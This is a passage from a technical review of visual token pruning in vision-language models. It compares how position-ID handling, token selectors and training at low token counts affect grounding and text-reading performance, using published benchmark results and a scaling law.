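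In LLaVA-1.5, blocking attention from the last token to the visual tokens in layers 8–15 reduced RefCOCO accuracy to 2.01 but left GQA at 62.47. Blocking it in layers 16–23 or 24–31 lowered neither score. The model therefore seems to extract an object's location in the middle layers, so a method that has discarded most visual tokens by then is at a disadvantage.

### Keeping the original IDs

The repair that Chien and colleagues propose, GAP, discards the same tokens as before but leaves the IDs of the others unchanged. *VPRune* (2026), which adopts the rule, writes the ID of a kept token as

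pᵢ = N_prefix + qᵢ,

where N_prefix is the number of tokens before the image and qᵢ is the patch's original place in the image. The text after the image starts at N_prefix + N, where N is the original number of visual tokens. If pruning leaves only patches 100, 300 and 500, they keep those places, and the question still starts where it would have started after a full image.

The gaps exist only in the numbering, so the language model has no extra tokens to process. With PruMerge+, a variant of PruMerge that keeps about a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's tokens, the first output token took 52.2 milliseconds without GAP and 52.5 with it, compared with 101.3 for the unpruned model.

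Chien and colleagues tested the repair on five models, keeping 50% of the visual tokens and choosing them by the encoder's class-token attention. The table gives average retained performance on the RefCOCO family.

| Model | IDs changed by pruning | Original IDs kept |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 26.8% | 92.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 63.3% | 86.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B with Llama 3 | 56.0% | 85.2% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 3.7% | 79.0% |
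| Shikra | 10.1% | 54.4% |

Repairing the position IDs raised LLaVA-1.5's score on the RefCOCO validation set from 15.34 to 51.42, compared with 56.14 without pruning. Half of its visual tokens were therefore nearly enough for grounding, despite the low score before the repair. The repair also raised its GQA score from 60.43 to 61.44, compared with 61.93 without pruning, so wrong position IDs had also caused part of the small loss on general questions.

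How much performance a model retains after the repair depends on the selector. On RefCOCO alone, Shikra retained 57% with tokens chosen by class-token attention and 90% with random tokens. The order was reversed for LLaVA-1.5, which retained 92% with class-token attention and 80% with random tokens. These differences did not appear without the repair, because scores were poor whichever tokens the selector kept.

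Yang, Lo and Liu later compared the two numbering schemes for FastV. With half of LLaVA-1.5's tokens removed after layer 2, accuracy on one RefCOCO test set was 3.9 with new IDs and 45.0 with the original ones. They therefore kept the original IDs in all their pruning baselines.

Their GQA results are harder to reconcile with GAP. Renumbering cut the GQA score from 58.9 to 5.3 in this test, but only from 55.0 to 40.8 when FastV removed more tokens after layer 3. Losing spatial information should not lower the score more when more tokens remain. One possible explanation is that changing the position IDs partway through the language model also disrupted the text it generated.

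### Pooling, compressed positions and remapping

Huang and colleagues compared FastV, SparseVLM and VisionZip with a simple baseline, average pooling. The table shows accuracy on a RefCOCO test set, where the full LLaVA-1.5 scored 58.30. The "remapped" columns show accuracy for the same method after a change to its position IDs.

| Method | 128 tokens | 128 tokens, remapped | 64 tokens | 64 tokens, remapped |
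|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | 10.34 | 13.41 | 2.73 | 4.52 |
| SparseVLM | 6.27 | – | 1.04 | – |
| VisionZip | 4.49 | 21.39 | 4.04 | 11.57 |
| Average pooling | 23.01 | – | 12.01 | – |

Pooling beat all three pruning methods at both budgets, even though it ignores the question and the content of the image. VisionZip, one of the best methods on general questions, was among the worst here. Huang and colleagues suggest that pooling does better because the averaged tokens still form a regular grid covering the whole image.

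They then sorted the ways of handling positions into three. VisionZip compresses the range, giving its 128 tokens consecutive IDs as though they came from a much smaller image. FastV keeps the original IDs, which leaves gaps. The third option, their own, keeps the relative spacing of the selected tokens and stretches it to fill the original range. A token with original index I gets the new position

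s + I(e − s)/I_max,

rounded up, where s and e are the first and last positions of the full image and I_max is the highest index that the selector kept.

If the selector keeps the last patch of the image, I_max equals e − s and the formula returns the original ID. For VisionZip, whose tokens come from all over the image, the remapping is therefore usually close to GAP. For FastV, which favours tokens near the end of the image, the remapping should change very little. This is consistent with FastV's small gains but does not explain why there was any gain.

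At 128 tokens, remapping raised VisionZip's score from 4.49 to 21.39, almost level with pooling, but this recovered only 31% of what VisionZip had lost. Huang and colleagues report that remapping helps more with large objects and still fails with small ones, which is what we would expect if the kept tokens no longer contained enough detail.

### Position damage against lost or badly chosen tokens

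The two studies' results can be compared because both used LLaVA-1.5. Retained performance here is measured on one RefCOCO split in each study.

| Method | Keep ratio | Retained before repair | Retained after repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-token attention | 50% | 27% | 92% | 88% |
| PruMerge+ | 25% | 6% | 51% | 48% |
| VisionZip | 22% | 8% | 37% | 31% |
| TRIM | 21% | 6% | 32% | 28% |
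| VisionZip | 11% | 7% | 20% | 14% |

TRIM selects tokens by their similarity to the question text. GAP raised the score of PruMerge+ from 3.56 to 28.70 and that of TRIM from 3.15 to 17.90. GAP thus recovers less as the keep ratio falls. This trend is only approximate because the rows use different selectors, but the two VisionZip results show it for a single method.

The last column does not neatly separate the loss caused by wrong position IDs from the loss caused by removing tokens. Wrong IDs can do severe damage even when every token is present, and removing three quarters of the tokens can halve performance even when the IDs are correct. Fixing either problem alone helps little if the other is severe enough. Correct IDs matter at every keep ratio, but they are sufficient only when pruning is mild.

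The kind of position damage that GAP repairs cannot explain FastV's grounding losses. In tests by Yang, Lo and Liu, FastV kept the original position IDs but retained only 46% of LLaVA-1.5's grounding performance at an average of 192 tokens and 0.6% at 64.

Part of the collapse occurs because these budgets are averages over layers. FastV processes all 576 tokens in the first three layers. To average 64 tokens over 32 layers, it can keep only (64 × 32 − 3 × 576)/29, or about 11, in each of the remaining 29. To average 128, it can keep only about 82 in each. FastV therefore has fewer tokens than the stated budget in the middle layers, where LLaVA-1.5 appears to locate objects.

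*CAR* compares methods on LLaVA-1.5 at an average of 64 tokens, with every method keeping the original positions. Its own method, which chooses tokens to cover the image, retained 59.0% of grounding performance, and Nüwa's retained 54.6%. At the same average token count and with the original positions kept, the choice of tokens and the layers at which they are removed can determine whether a method retains almost no grounding performance or more than half.

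### Nüwa's method

Huang and colleagues designed their pruning method, also called Nüwa, to preserve the layout of the image. It first divides the encoder's output into small square regions and picks the strongest tokens in each, so that every part of the image is represented. A token's strength is the attention it receives from the class token multiplied by the length of its key vector. The quarter of the chosen tokens with the longest key vectors stay unchanged, and the rest absorb similar tokens from nearby. Halfway through the language model, a second stage keeps the tokens most similar to the question.

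| Average tokens | Grounding retained, Nüwa | Grounding retained, VisionZip | General tasks retained, Nüwa | General tasks retained, VisionZip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 75.2% | 8.1% | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| 64 | 47.2% | 7.3% | 94.9% | 94.0% |

The two methods perform almost equally on general tasks, so a comparison limited to those tasks would show almost none of the difference between them. Yang, Lo and Liu used the official code and obtained even higher grounding figures for Nüwa, 90.9% at 128 tokens and 54.6% at 64.

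Dividing the image into regions accounts for almost all of the gain. This step raised Nüwa's RefCOCO score from 6.35 to 45.09 at an average of 128 tokens, while its GQA score rose only from 59.62 to 60.18. The step spreads the tokens across the image and, according to Huang and colleagues, also acts as a more precise form of remapping, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of better coverage from that of better positions.

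The comparison with VisionZip also gives Nüwa an advantage in token count. At an average of 128 tokens, Nüwa processes 224 in the first half of the language model and 32 in the second, whereas VisionZip processes 128 throughout. Nüwa thus has 75% more tokens in layers 8–15. Replacing its question-aware second stage with random selection lowered its RefCOCO score only from 45.09 to 44.30, so it matters little which tokens are kept at that point.

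### Flawed selection as an alternative explanation

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *D²Pruner*, attribute the localization failure to how tokens are selected rather than to position IDs. Attention-based methods inherit the model's bias toward certain parts of the image. Diversity-based methods, such as DivPrune and DART, compare tokens only by content and ignore both the question and the patches' locations.

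To correct the first problem, Zhang and colleagues averaged the attention maps of 1,000 random photographs, using the same general prompt for each. They then divided a new image's attention scores by this average, so a token ranks highly only if it receives more attention than is usual for its position. To correct the second, they linked tokens that were similar in content and adjacent in the image. The selector takes the highest-ranked token, excludes its linked neighbours and repeats the process with the remaining tokens.

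The table gives average retained performance on the RefCOCO family.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5, 50% kept | LLaVA-1.5, 40% kept | InternVL-2.5-8B, 25% kept | InternVL-2.5-8B, 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | 80.4% | 70.8% | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| DivPrune | 29.0% | 18.8% | 81.0% | 40.7% |
| DART | 78.5% | 66.9% | 74.3% | 22.2% |
| D²Pruner | 90.0% | 85.9% | 94.7% | 85.7% |

The results for InternVL-2.5 at a keep ratio of 10% are strong evidence that which tokens are kept matters. D²Pruner retained 86% of grounding performance and FastV retained 35%, although both prune inside the language model and keep the same share of tokens. Because the two methods work so similarly, different position handling is unlikely to explain the gap. Other models may not be able to ground objects with a tenth of their tokens, because InternVL-2.5 splits large images into tiles and usually starts with many more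 tokens than LLaVA-1.5.

The cause of DivPrune's collapse on LLaVA-1.5 is less clear. Removing only a quarter of the tokens reduced its performance by 38%, compared with 5% for FastV. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to DivPrune's selecting tokens without regard to spatial structure. But in GAP's tests, even an evenly spaced selection, which preserves that structure, collapsed after renumbering, so changed IDs could also produce a loss of this size. Testing DivPrune on LLaVA-1.5 with both numbering schemes would show whether renumbering is the cause.

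Yin and colleagues kept the original position IDs when they tested DivPrune on two newer models. With 40% of visual tokens kept, DivPrune retained 91.5% of grounding performance on Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only 29.4% on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. Unrepaired position IDs therefore cannot fully explain DivPrune's failures, and the outcome depends heavily on the model.

### Models with two-dimensional positions

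Qwen3-VL, like Qwen2.5-VL, numbers rows and columns separately. As long as the tokens keep these coordinates, two vertically adjacent patches differ by one row and no columns, however many patches a method removes between them in the sequence. Pruning therefore cannot mix up rows and columns the way renumbering does in LLaVA-1.5.

Keeping the original positions does not protect grounding from heavy pruning. Yang, Lo and Liu tested three models this way, and the table shows the performance each retained on the RefCOCO family at three average keep ratios.

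| Model | Method | 33% kept | 22% kept | 11% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | FastV | 45.5% | 19.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | FastV | 53.7% | 21.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | FastV | 59.1% | 34.7% | 5.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | PyramidDrop | 71.3% | 53.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | PyramidDrop | 62.9% | 29.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | PyramidDrop | 69.5% | 38.9% | 12.9% |

The Qwen models did somewhat better than LLaVA-1.5 with FastV and worse with PyramidDrop. Neither result suggests that two-dimensional positions make a model robust. With Nüwa, Qwen2.5-VL retained 96.4% of its grounding performance with 50% of its visual tokens and 83.8% with 25%, so these models can ground objects with far fewer tokens when the selected tokens cover the image.

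Two studies of computer interfaces argue that keeping the original coordinates may not be enough. One of them, *FocusUI* (2026), examines models that locate items such as buttons in screenshots. It attributes errors in the predicted locations to the jumps in row and column positions left by pruning, and adds a special marker token to preserve continuity. GAP deliberately creates similar jumps, which harm LLaVA-1.5 much less than renumbering does. *FocusUI* also reports a sharp drop in accuracy for existing pruning methods, but those methods remove content too, so the drop cannot be attributed to the jumps alone.

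*Where and How to Prune* (2026) likewise finds that pruning can degrade spatial perception in Qwen models even when every remaining token keeps its original position. It points out that two-dimensional RoPE, like the original, gives attention only the distance between two positions, so a token's place is defined by its distances from other tokens. Pruning leaves the distances between the remaining tokens unchanged but removes many of the reference points around them, which could make a location harder to work out.

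Yin and colleagues found that a model can learn to avoid much of the remaining loss if it is trained with pruning switched on. Before this training, SAINT, which drops similar tokens inside the vision encoder, retained only 4.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's grounding performance at a keep ratio of 10%, even though it kept the original position IDs. After the training, it retained 64.8% at the same keep ratio, with the same selection rule and numbering scheme. The training also changed the encoder, so the rule may have picked more useful tokens than before. Even so, the recovery shows that a tenth of the tokens can hold enough information to avoid most of the original loss, and that the numbering did not cause most of it.

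## Reading text across ten pruning methods and three model families

Pruning usually harms reading more than it harms general question answering. In *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* (2025), Peng, Du and colleagues removed two thirds of the visual tokens from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Most methods cut its OCRBench score by roughly a third but its POPE score by less than 8%. LLaVA-1.5 looks like an exception, largely because it could read little text before pruning. The loss depends heavily on how the tokens are selected, and several carefully designed selectors do no better than random selection.

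### Reading against general questions in one model

Earlier papers on pruning used different prompts and scoring programs and kept different fractions of the visual tokens, so their results are hard to compare. Peng and colleagues therefore built UniPruneBench, which covers ten methods, ten benchmarks and five models from the LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL families. Not every method ran on every model. None of the methods needs retraining, and those that prune inside the language model do so at layer 2.

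*QCPruner* (2026) describes OCRBench as a mix of word recognition, questions about signs and documents, extraction of key information and handwritten expressions. ScienceQA consists of multiple-choice science questions. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL-3B's scores on these two benchmarks and on POPE. G-Prune, one of the methods, passes importance scores between tokens and keeps the most representative ones.

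| Method | OCRBench, 33% kept | POPE, 33% kept | ScienceQA, 33% kept | OCRBench, 11% kept | POPE, 11% kept | ScienceQA, 11% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 82.3 | 86.7 | 81.0 | 82.3 | 86.7 | 81.0 |
| Random, before the language model | 55.0 | 83.6 | 79.0 | 30.5 | 76.0 | 77.0 |
| Random, inside the language model | 55.5 | 84.3 | 80.0 | 30.8 | 77.2 | 77.0 |
| G-Prune | 54.6 | 83.7 | 80.0 | 14.5 | 68.6 | 75.0 |
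| FastV | 50.7 | 85.4 | 80.0 | 18.6 | 72.1 | 79.0 |
| DART | 56.0 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 29.5 | 68.0 | 81.0 |
| DivPrune | 64.9 | 86.4 | 80.0 | 43.1 | 81.7 | 78.0 |

With a third of its visual tokens, the model retained 92–100% of its POPE score. It retained 62–68% of its OCRBench score with every method except DivPrune, which reached 79%. With a ninth of its visual tokens, it retained 78–94% on POPE and 18–52% on OCRBench.

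The ScienceQA scores vary the least, but they are weak evidence about visual tokens. Peng and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 with VTW, which removes every visual token after a chosen layer and so comes close to a test without the image. The OCRBench score fell from 30.2 to 0.9, but ScienceQA fell only from 68.2 to 63.1. Most of the ScienceQA score evidently comes from the question text and general knowledge.

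Random pruning also gives a rough idea of how widely the text in OCRBench images is spread over the tokens. If every answer depended on one particular token, keeping a random third of the tokens would preserve about 33% of the score, and keeping a random ninth about 11%. The model retained 67% and 37%, so many answers must be recoverable from any of several tokens, or from context. The image settings probably contribute. Peng and colleagues set a minimum size equivalent to 256 visual tokens, so a small crop of a single word would be enlarged until the word covered many tokens, while words on a dense page would not have these spare tokens.

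Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows the same contrast. With a third of the tokens, its OCRBench score fell from 78.3 to between 50.5 and 65.4, and its POPE score fell from 87.5 to between 81.9 and 84.4. The results for this model need some caution because six of G-Prune's scores at this keep ratio match those of random pruning exactly, which looks like a copying error.

Peng and colleagues call text recognition the most vulnerable task, but some other scores fell further. On Math-Vision, a set of mathematics problems with figures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped from 24.3 to between 9.1 and 9.8 with a third of its visual tokens, and stayed at about that level with only a ninth. The unpruned 3B model scores 9.9 on the same problems. Because the loss appeared all at once and then stopped growing, it may have more to do with how the test was run than with missing visual detail.

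### Random selection as a rival

On OCRBench, both random versions beat FastV and G-Prune at the two keep ratios in the table, and at 11% they also slightly outperformed DART. Random selection uses no information about the image or the question, so a method that scores below it must be systematically discarding useful tokens or keeping too many that duplicate one another.

Wen and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion nine months earlier with LLaVA-1.5. They compared FastV and SparseVLM with random selection and with average pooling at the second layer of the language model. The two simple baselines scored higher on nearly two thirds of the benchmarks. The table shows average retained performance over eight benchmarks and the TextVQA score, which is 58.2 with all 576 tokens. Reverse FastV is a control that keeps the tokens with the lowest attention.

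| Method | Average retained, 144 tokens | TextVQA, 144 tokens | Average retained, 64 tokens | TextVQA, 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.0% | 51.7 | 89.1% | 48.2 |
| Pooling | 96.4% | 53.4 | 87.6% | 49.4 |
| FastV | 89.8% | 53.6 | 78.2% | 47.8 |
| Reverse FastV | 70.8% | 36.9 | 61.8% | 35.9 |
| SparseVLM | 93.5% | 54.9 | 87.3% | 51.8 |

Reverse FastV did far worse than FastV, so attention carries some information about which tokens matter. But random selection beat both on average, which Wen and colleagues attribute to its more even coverage of the image.

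TextVQA was the only benchmark in the table's average where attention-based methods were competitive with the simple baselines, and SparseVLM had the best score at both budgets. Some of that performance may come from the prompt rather than the image. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same full score for LLaVA-1.5, 58.3, and the model still scored 43.0 when VTW removed all visual tokens early enough to leave an average of 64 per layer. In a 32-layer model, that means removing them after about the fourth layer. The model could hardly have read signs and labels in so few layers, but it could have copied answers from recognised text in the prompt.

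Random selection also has a surprisingly high average on LLaVA-1.5 in UniPruneBench, 52.3 against 49.0 for DivPrune with a third of the tokens kept. That lead comes entirely from the Chinese version of MMBench, where DivPrune scored 12.3 and random selection 41.6. Without that benchmark, DivPrune leads 55.1 to 54.1. Missing visual detail probably didn't cause the low score, because DivPrune selects tokens without using the question and scored 60.4 on the English version. Wu and colleagues measured 56.2 for DivPrune on the Chinese version with the same number of tokens, so the 12.3 probably reflects a problem with the evaluation. On OCRBench, random selection with a third of LLaVA-1.5's tokens scored 24.8 and beat only PruMerge and VTW.

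Question-aware selection should have an advantage in reading because the question often indicates which text matters, but whether it does depends on the form of the question. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested question-aware selection on photographs containing small words. They asked the model whether the image contained an exact string, which was either a word from the photograph or that word with a character changed or removed. Their selector favours tokens that resemble the string in the question. With 30% of its visual tokens, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 78.6% of questions correctly using this selector, 73.9% using random tokens and 72.3% using an even grid. It scored 78.3% with all tokens.

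The advantage disappeared on ordinary questions. Liu, Qiu and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5 on TextVQA and DocVQA at a keep ratio of 70%, and versions of their selector trailed random selection in all four combinations of model and benchmark. A question such as "what is the total?" doesn't contain the number the model has to find, so selecting tokens by similarity to the question may favor the label over the answer.

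### Scores with little room to fall

SEED-Bench-2-Plus also tests reading, with 2,300 questions about charts, maps and web pages. Pruning seems to hurt LLaVA-1.5 very little on this benchmark. The model scored 38.8 with all its tokens, and the 27 results that Peng and colleagues report for nine methods at three keep ratios all lie between 36.2 and 40.6. The highest score came from keeping a randomly selected third of the tokens.

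SEED-Bench-2-Plus questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25. The practical floor is higher, since LLaVA-1.5 still scored 36.9 to 38.3 with VTW, which almost eliminated its ability to answer OCRBench questions. At most two points of the full score therefore seem to depend on visual tokens beyond the early layers. With 2,300 questions, a score near 39 has a standard error of about one point, so the rise to 40.6 could easily be chance.

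In the original evaluation in *SEED-Bench-2-Plus* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2024), more than a dozen models scored between 28 and 32, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 36.8. We can learn almost nothing about whether pruning preserves the ability to read text from models that score this low.

Guessing also makes the losses of stronger models look smaller. With a random ninth of its visual tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 68.0 to 48.0 on SEED-Bench-2-Plus, retaining 71% of its score. If the 25 points available by guessing are subtracted from both scores, it retained 53%. On OCRBench, where the model must write out the answer, it retained 37%.

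UniPruneBench has no OCRBench results for InternVL3, so its only evidence on reading for this family comes from SEED-Bench-2-Plus. InternVL3-8B's score on that benchmark fell from 69.5 to between 52 and 56 when it kept a ninth of its visual tokens, a loss of 19–25%. Its POPE score fell by no more than 6%. After the same correction for guessing, the reading loss would be 30–39%.

LLaVA-1.5's results on OCRBench need a different explanation, because a model can score almost no points there by guessing. The table compares LLaVA-1.5's losses with Qwen2.5-VL-3B's when each model keeps a ninth of its visual tokens.

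| Model and method | All tokens | 11% kept | Points lost | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, random | 30.2 | 19.1 | 11.1 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, random | 82.3 | 30.5 | 51.8 | 37% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DivPrune | 30.2 | 26.9 | 3.3 | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DivPrune | 82.3 | 43.1 | 39.2 | 52% |

LLaVA-1.5 probably retains more of its performance because the 30% of questions it answers correctly are the easy ones. A low score alone would not raise retained performance. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every image to 336 pixels, so the text it can still read must be large, and large text covers many patches. Qwen2.5-VL also reads smaller text, which covers few patches and is more easily lost in pruning. Scoring Qwen2.5-VL only on the questions that LLaVA-1.5 answers correctly would test this explanation.

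The keep ratios are not strictly comparable either. Wen and colleagues point out that Qwen2-VL is trained to combine four neighbouring patches into each visual token, so removing one of its tokens may discard more detail than removing one from LLaVA-1.5.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues found an even clearer case of a weak reader. On their yes/no test, where guessing would give 50%, LLaVA-1.5 was right 62.5% of the time with all its visual tokens and 66.9% of the time with a random 40% of them. They also measured how well the model's preference for "yes" separated words that were in the photographs from altered versions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.666 with the real photographs and 0.693 when they were replaced with blank grey images. It seems to have relied on a language prior that favours real words over misspelled ones, and pruning visual tokens can't do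 much damage to an ability that comes from the spelling of the question.

### How much the selector matters on a stronger reader

*Disagree to Prune* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) fills the gap left by UniPruneBench by testing eight existing methods on a larger model, InternVL3-38B. The table shows five of these methods at a keep ratio of 10%.

| Method | OCRBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 85.4 | 90.8 |
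| VisionZip | 16.5 | 87.3 |
| ToMe | 21.9 | 88.0 |
| FastV | 44.8 | 85.8 |
| SGL | 73.4 | 89.6 |
| IF-Prune | 81.2 | 90.2 |

The five POPE scores differ by at most five points, while the OCRBench scores differ by as much as 65. VisionZip scores slightly higher than FastV on POPE but far lower on OCRBench, so a developer who relied on POPE could choose the worse method for reading text.

SGL ranks tokens by the attention of a small vision-language model that has already processed the full image and the question. IF-Prune uses an estimate of importance learned on a small model. Both methods require running a second model, but IF-Prune retained 95% of the OCRBench score. A tenth of the tokens is enough for the tested model to answer most of the questions if the selector chooses them well.

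Li, Xie and colleagues found that, with a strong ranking of tokens, pruning harms the answers to only a few questions, mostly those that depend on a small detail such as a word or a digit. Their method, PRUDENT, first answers every question with about half the budget and compares that answer with one from a small model that sees the full image. When the two disagree, the large model usually answers again with more tokens. At an average keep ratio of 10%, this raised the OCRBench score to 82.5.

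The best type of selector can change with the model and the image. DivPrune, which selects for variety, led on OCRBench in both Qwen2.5-VL models. In LLaVA-1.5, *AgilePruner* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that attention-based selection scored 140 and diversity-based selection 130 on the text-recognition part of MME, with 64 tokens kept. On POPE, diversity-based selection scored higher, at 86.0 against 77.4. The paper attributes this difference to the images. It says the text-recognition images have plain backgrounds and a few key elements, so attention-based selection finds the relevant patches easily, while POPE's scenes contain many objects, which variety helps to cover.

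The gap between reading and general questions also appeared in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DivPrune. Cutting the visual tokens from 1,225 to 512 lowered the OCRBench score from 84.1 to 78.5 and the MMBench score from 83.2 to 81.8. At 256 tokens, OCRBench fell to 66.4 and MMBench to 80.3.

The agreement between these studies makes the pattern convincing, but comparing benchmark scores can't identify its cause. OCRBench and POPE differ in their images, in the size of the relevant detail and in how much guessing can raise the score. The pruning methods differ in which tokens they keep and where they prune. Peng and colleagues also shortened the list of position IDs to match the remaining tokens, and the changed positions might account for some of the damage to reading. Separating these causes requires experiments that change one at a time. IF-Prune's result at least rules out the simplest explanation,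 that reading fails at a 10% keep ratio because so few tokens can't hold the necessary information.

### Reading uses visual tokens in deeper layers

To look for a difference inside the language model, Wu and colleagues removed all the visual tokens after different layers and recorded the point from which this no longer lowered the score. They call it the information horizon. The table shows roughly where it falls in three models.

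| Model | ScienceQA, MME and POPE | OCRBench and TextVQA |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | Layer 15 | Layer 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28 layers) | Layer 20 | Layer 27 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Layer 20 | Layer 34 |

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general tasks therefore need visual tokens for about 70% of the model's depth, and reading needs them almost to the end. In LLaVA-1.5, reading also needs visual tokens until later layers than grounding seems to. When Huang and colleagues blocked the last token's attention to the visual tokens after layer 15, RefCOCO accuracy did not fall.

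To find out what individual tokens contribute, Wu and colleagues ran the model twice from a given layer. In the first run they kept all the text and a single visual token, and in the second they kept only the text. The information in visual token k at layer i is

Iᵢ(k) = p(correct answer | text and token k) − p(correct answer | text alone),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the first token of the correct answer. If the probability is 0.5 with the visual token and 0.3 without it, the token's information is 0.2.

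They test each token alone because removing one from the full set usually changes very little, as other tokens carry similar content. In the early layers of LLaVA-1.5, the scores vary widely across the image. In a photograph of a baseball player, for example, tokens around the player score high and those on the grass score low. By layer 16, nearly all the scores are close to zero, so no selector can find tokens that are much better than the rest.

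Wu and colleagues checked the measure by removing the 75% of tokens with the lowest scores at layer 10. LLaVA-1.5's performance improved by 27.8% on MME and 6.1% on TextVQA. They conclude that uninformative tokens distract the model. However, the scores are based on the correct answer, so this selection favours tokens that push the model towards it, which may explain part of the improvement.

Testing tokens one at a time can also miss information the model needs for reading. If a number covers four patches, each patch alone may not bring the model closer to the answer, so all four would appear to contain no information. The information horizon doesn't have this problem, because Wu and colleagues located it by removing all the visual tokens together and measuring accuracy.

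They attribute the later horizon in Qwen2.5-VL to its stronger visual ability, which lets it keep extracting useful detail in layers where LLaVA-1.5 gains nothing more. That is plausible, but the models also differ in their encoders, training, resolution and number of layers. LLaVA-1.5's weakness at reading could also make its horizon appear earlier, because removing tokens can't lower its accuracy on text it already fails to read. The difference between tasks is better supported than the difference between models, because it appears within each of the three models.

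The horizon also explains when random pruning is good enough. In Qwen2.5-VL, established methods had no advantage over random selection from layer 21 onwards on MME, but kept their advantage until layer 24 on TextVQA. Wu and colleagues therefore combined a designed selector in the early layers with random pruning near the end. At an average keep ratio of 50%, adding random pruning at layer 25 raised DART's OCRBench score from 75.5 to 77.9, partly because the late cut let them keep slightly more tokens in the earlier layers. The same change lowered DivPrune's score from 84.1 to 83.3.

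Removing every visual token near the end of the model was riskier. When Wu and colleagues removed them all at layer 26 of 28, DivPrune's MMBench score stayed at 79.4, but its TextVQA score fell from 83.1 to 75.8.

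## Models trained to work with few tokens: reasoning and reading scale differently

A model trained from the start on compressed images can answer many everyday questions from a few dozen visual tokens, and some from a single one. Compression harms reading more than reasoning. The curves that Li, Goyal and colleagues fitted to models trained at different token counts imply that a 16-fold cut in tokens raises the reducible error by about 4% on reasoning benchmarks and 14% on reading benchmarks. Text can still be compressed. In late 2025, a model built for transcription recovered about 97% of a printed page from roughly a tenth as many visual tokens as the page had text tokens.

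### Training with few tokens instead of pruning later

A pruned model can fail because the remaining tokens lack the answer or because it never learned to use an incomplete grid. Yin and colleagues showed through retraining that unfamiliarity with incomplete grids often accounts for much of the drop in performance.

Training at a low token count from the start avoids that problem. Li, Goyal and colleagues placed a learned compressor between the CLIP encoder and the language model. It divides the 24 × 24 grid of patches into equal squares and turns each square into one token, which can draw on every patch in the square. Each token covers 2 × 2 patches when there are 144 tokens, 4 × 4 when there are 36, and the whole image when there is only one. The language model receives the same complete, regular grid in training and testing, so no neighbours are missing and the position IDs are intact.

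Any remaining loss comes from information that the compressor did not pass on or that the language model did not learn to extract. A better compressor or longer training might reduce this loss, so a trained model's score is a lower bound on how much a given number of tokens can hold.

### The scaling law

Li, Goyal and colleagues trained models around Qwen-1.5 language models with 0.5, 1.8, 4 and 7 billion parameters, using 576, 144, 64, 36, 16, 4 or 1 visual tokens. They averaged the error over nine benchmarks that they class as visual reasoning: MME, GQA, AI2D, MMBench, MMMU, ScienceQA, POPE, ChartQA and MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images. They then fitted the law

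Y(N, T) = (A / N^α)(B / T^β) + D.

Y is the average error, N is the number of parameters in the language model, and T is the number of visual tokens. D is the error that would remain no matter how large the model was or how many tokens it received. The product of A and B sets the scale of the remaining, reducible error, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly that error falls as the model grows or receives more tokens. The law predicted the error of a 14-billion-parameter model to within 2%, although that model was not used to fit the law.

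A separate fit to DocVQA and TextVQA gave very different exponents.

| Tasks | α (parameters) | β (visual tokens) | Reducible error with 1/16 of the parameters | Reducible error with 1/16 of the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | 0.077 | 0.015 | × 1.24 | × 1.04 |
| Reading | 0.029 | 0.048 | × 1.08 | × 1.14 |

The last column follows from the law. Cutting the tokens from 576 to 36 multiplies the reducible error by 16^β, which is 16^0.015 = 1.04 for reasoning and 16^0.048 = 1.14 for reading. If the reducible error were 40 percentage points in both cases, it would rise to 41.7 for reasoning and 45.7 for reading.

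### Why the best token count is one or as many as possible

Compute is again roughly parameters multiplied by tokens. If the system can process the question in advance and store the result, only the T visual tokens count, and a fixed compute budget C allows a model of size N = C / T. Substituting this into the law makes the reducible error proportional to T^(α − β).

For reasoning, α − β is 0.062. At a fixed compute budget, the error therefore grows with the number of tokens, and the best choice is one token and the largest model the budget allows. For reading, α − β is −0.019, so the error keeps falling as tokens are added and the best choice is all 576. A 7-billion-parameter model with 36 tokens uses the same compute as a 0.5-billion-parameter model with 504. According to the law, the larger model's reducible error is 15% lower on reasoning and 5% higher on reading.

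The optimum of one token depends on the question costing nothing. If the model must also process Q text tokens, the cost becomes N(Q + T), and the error is lowest at

T = βQ / (α − β).

With 50 text tokens, this gives about 12 visual tokens, close to the 16 that Li, Goyal and colleagues recommend. They did not count generated text because their benchmarks need only short answers, but it adds to the compute in the same way. A model that reads and writes 1,000 text tokens per question would do best with about 240 visual tokens, so the case for extreme compression is weaker for models that reason at length before answering.

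The budget also leaves out the vision encoder, CLIP, which processes all 576 patches regardless of compression. By the same measure, CLIP does about 25 times as much computation as a 7-billion-parameter language model with a single visual token. Going from 16 tokens to one would cut the language model's computation by 94% but the whole system's by only 37%.

### How much the image contributed

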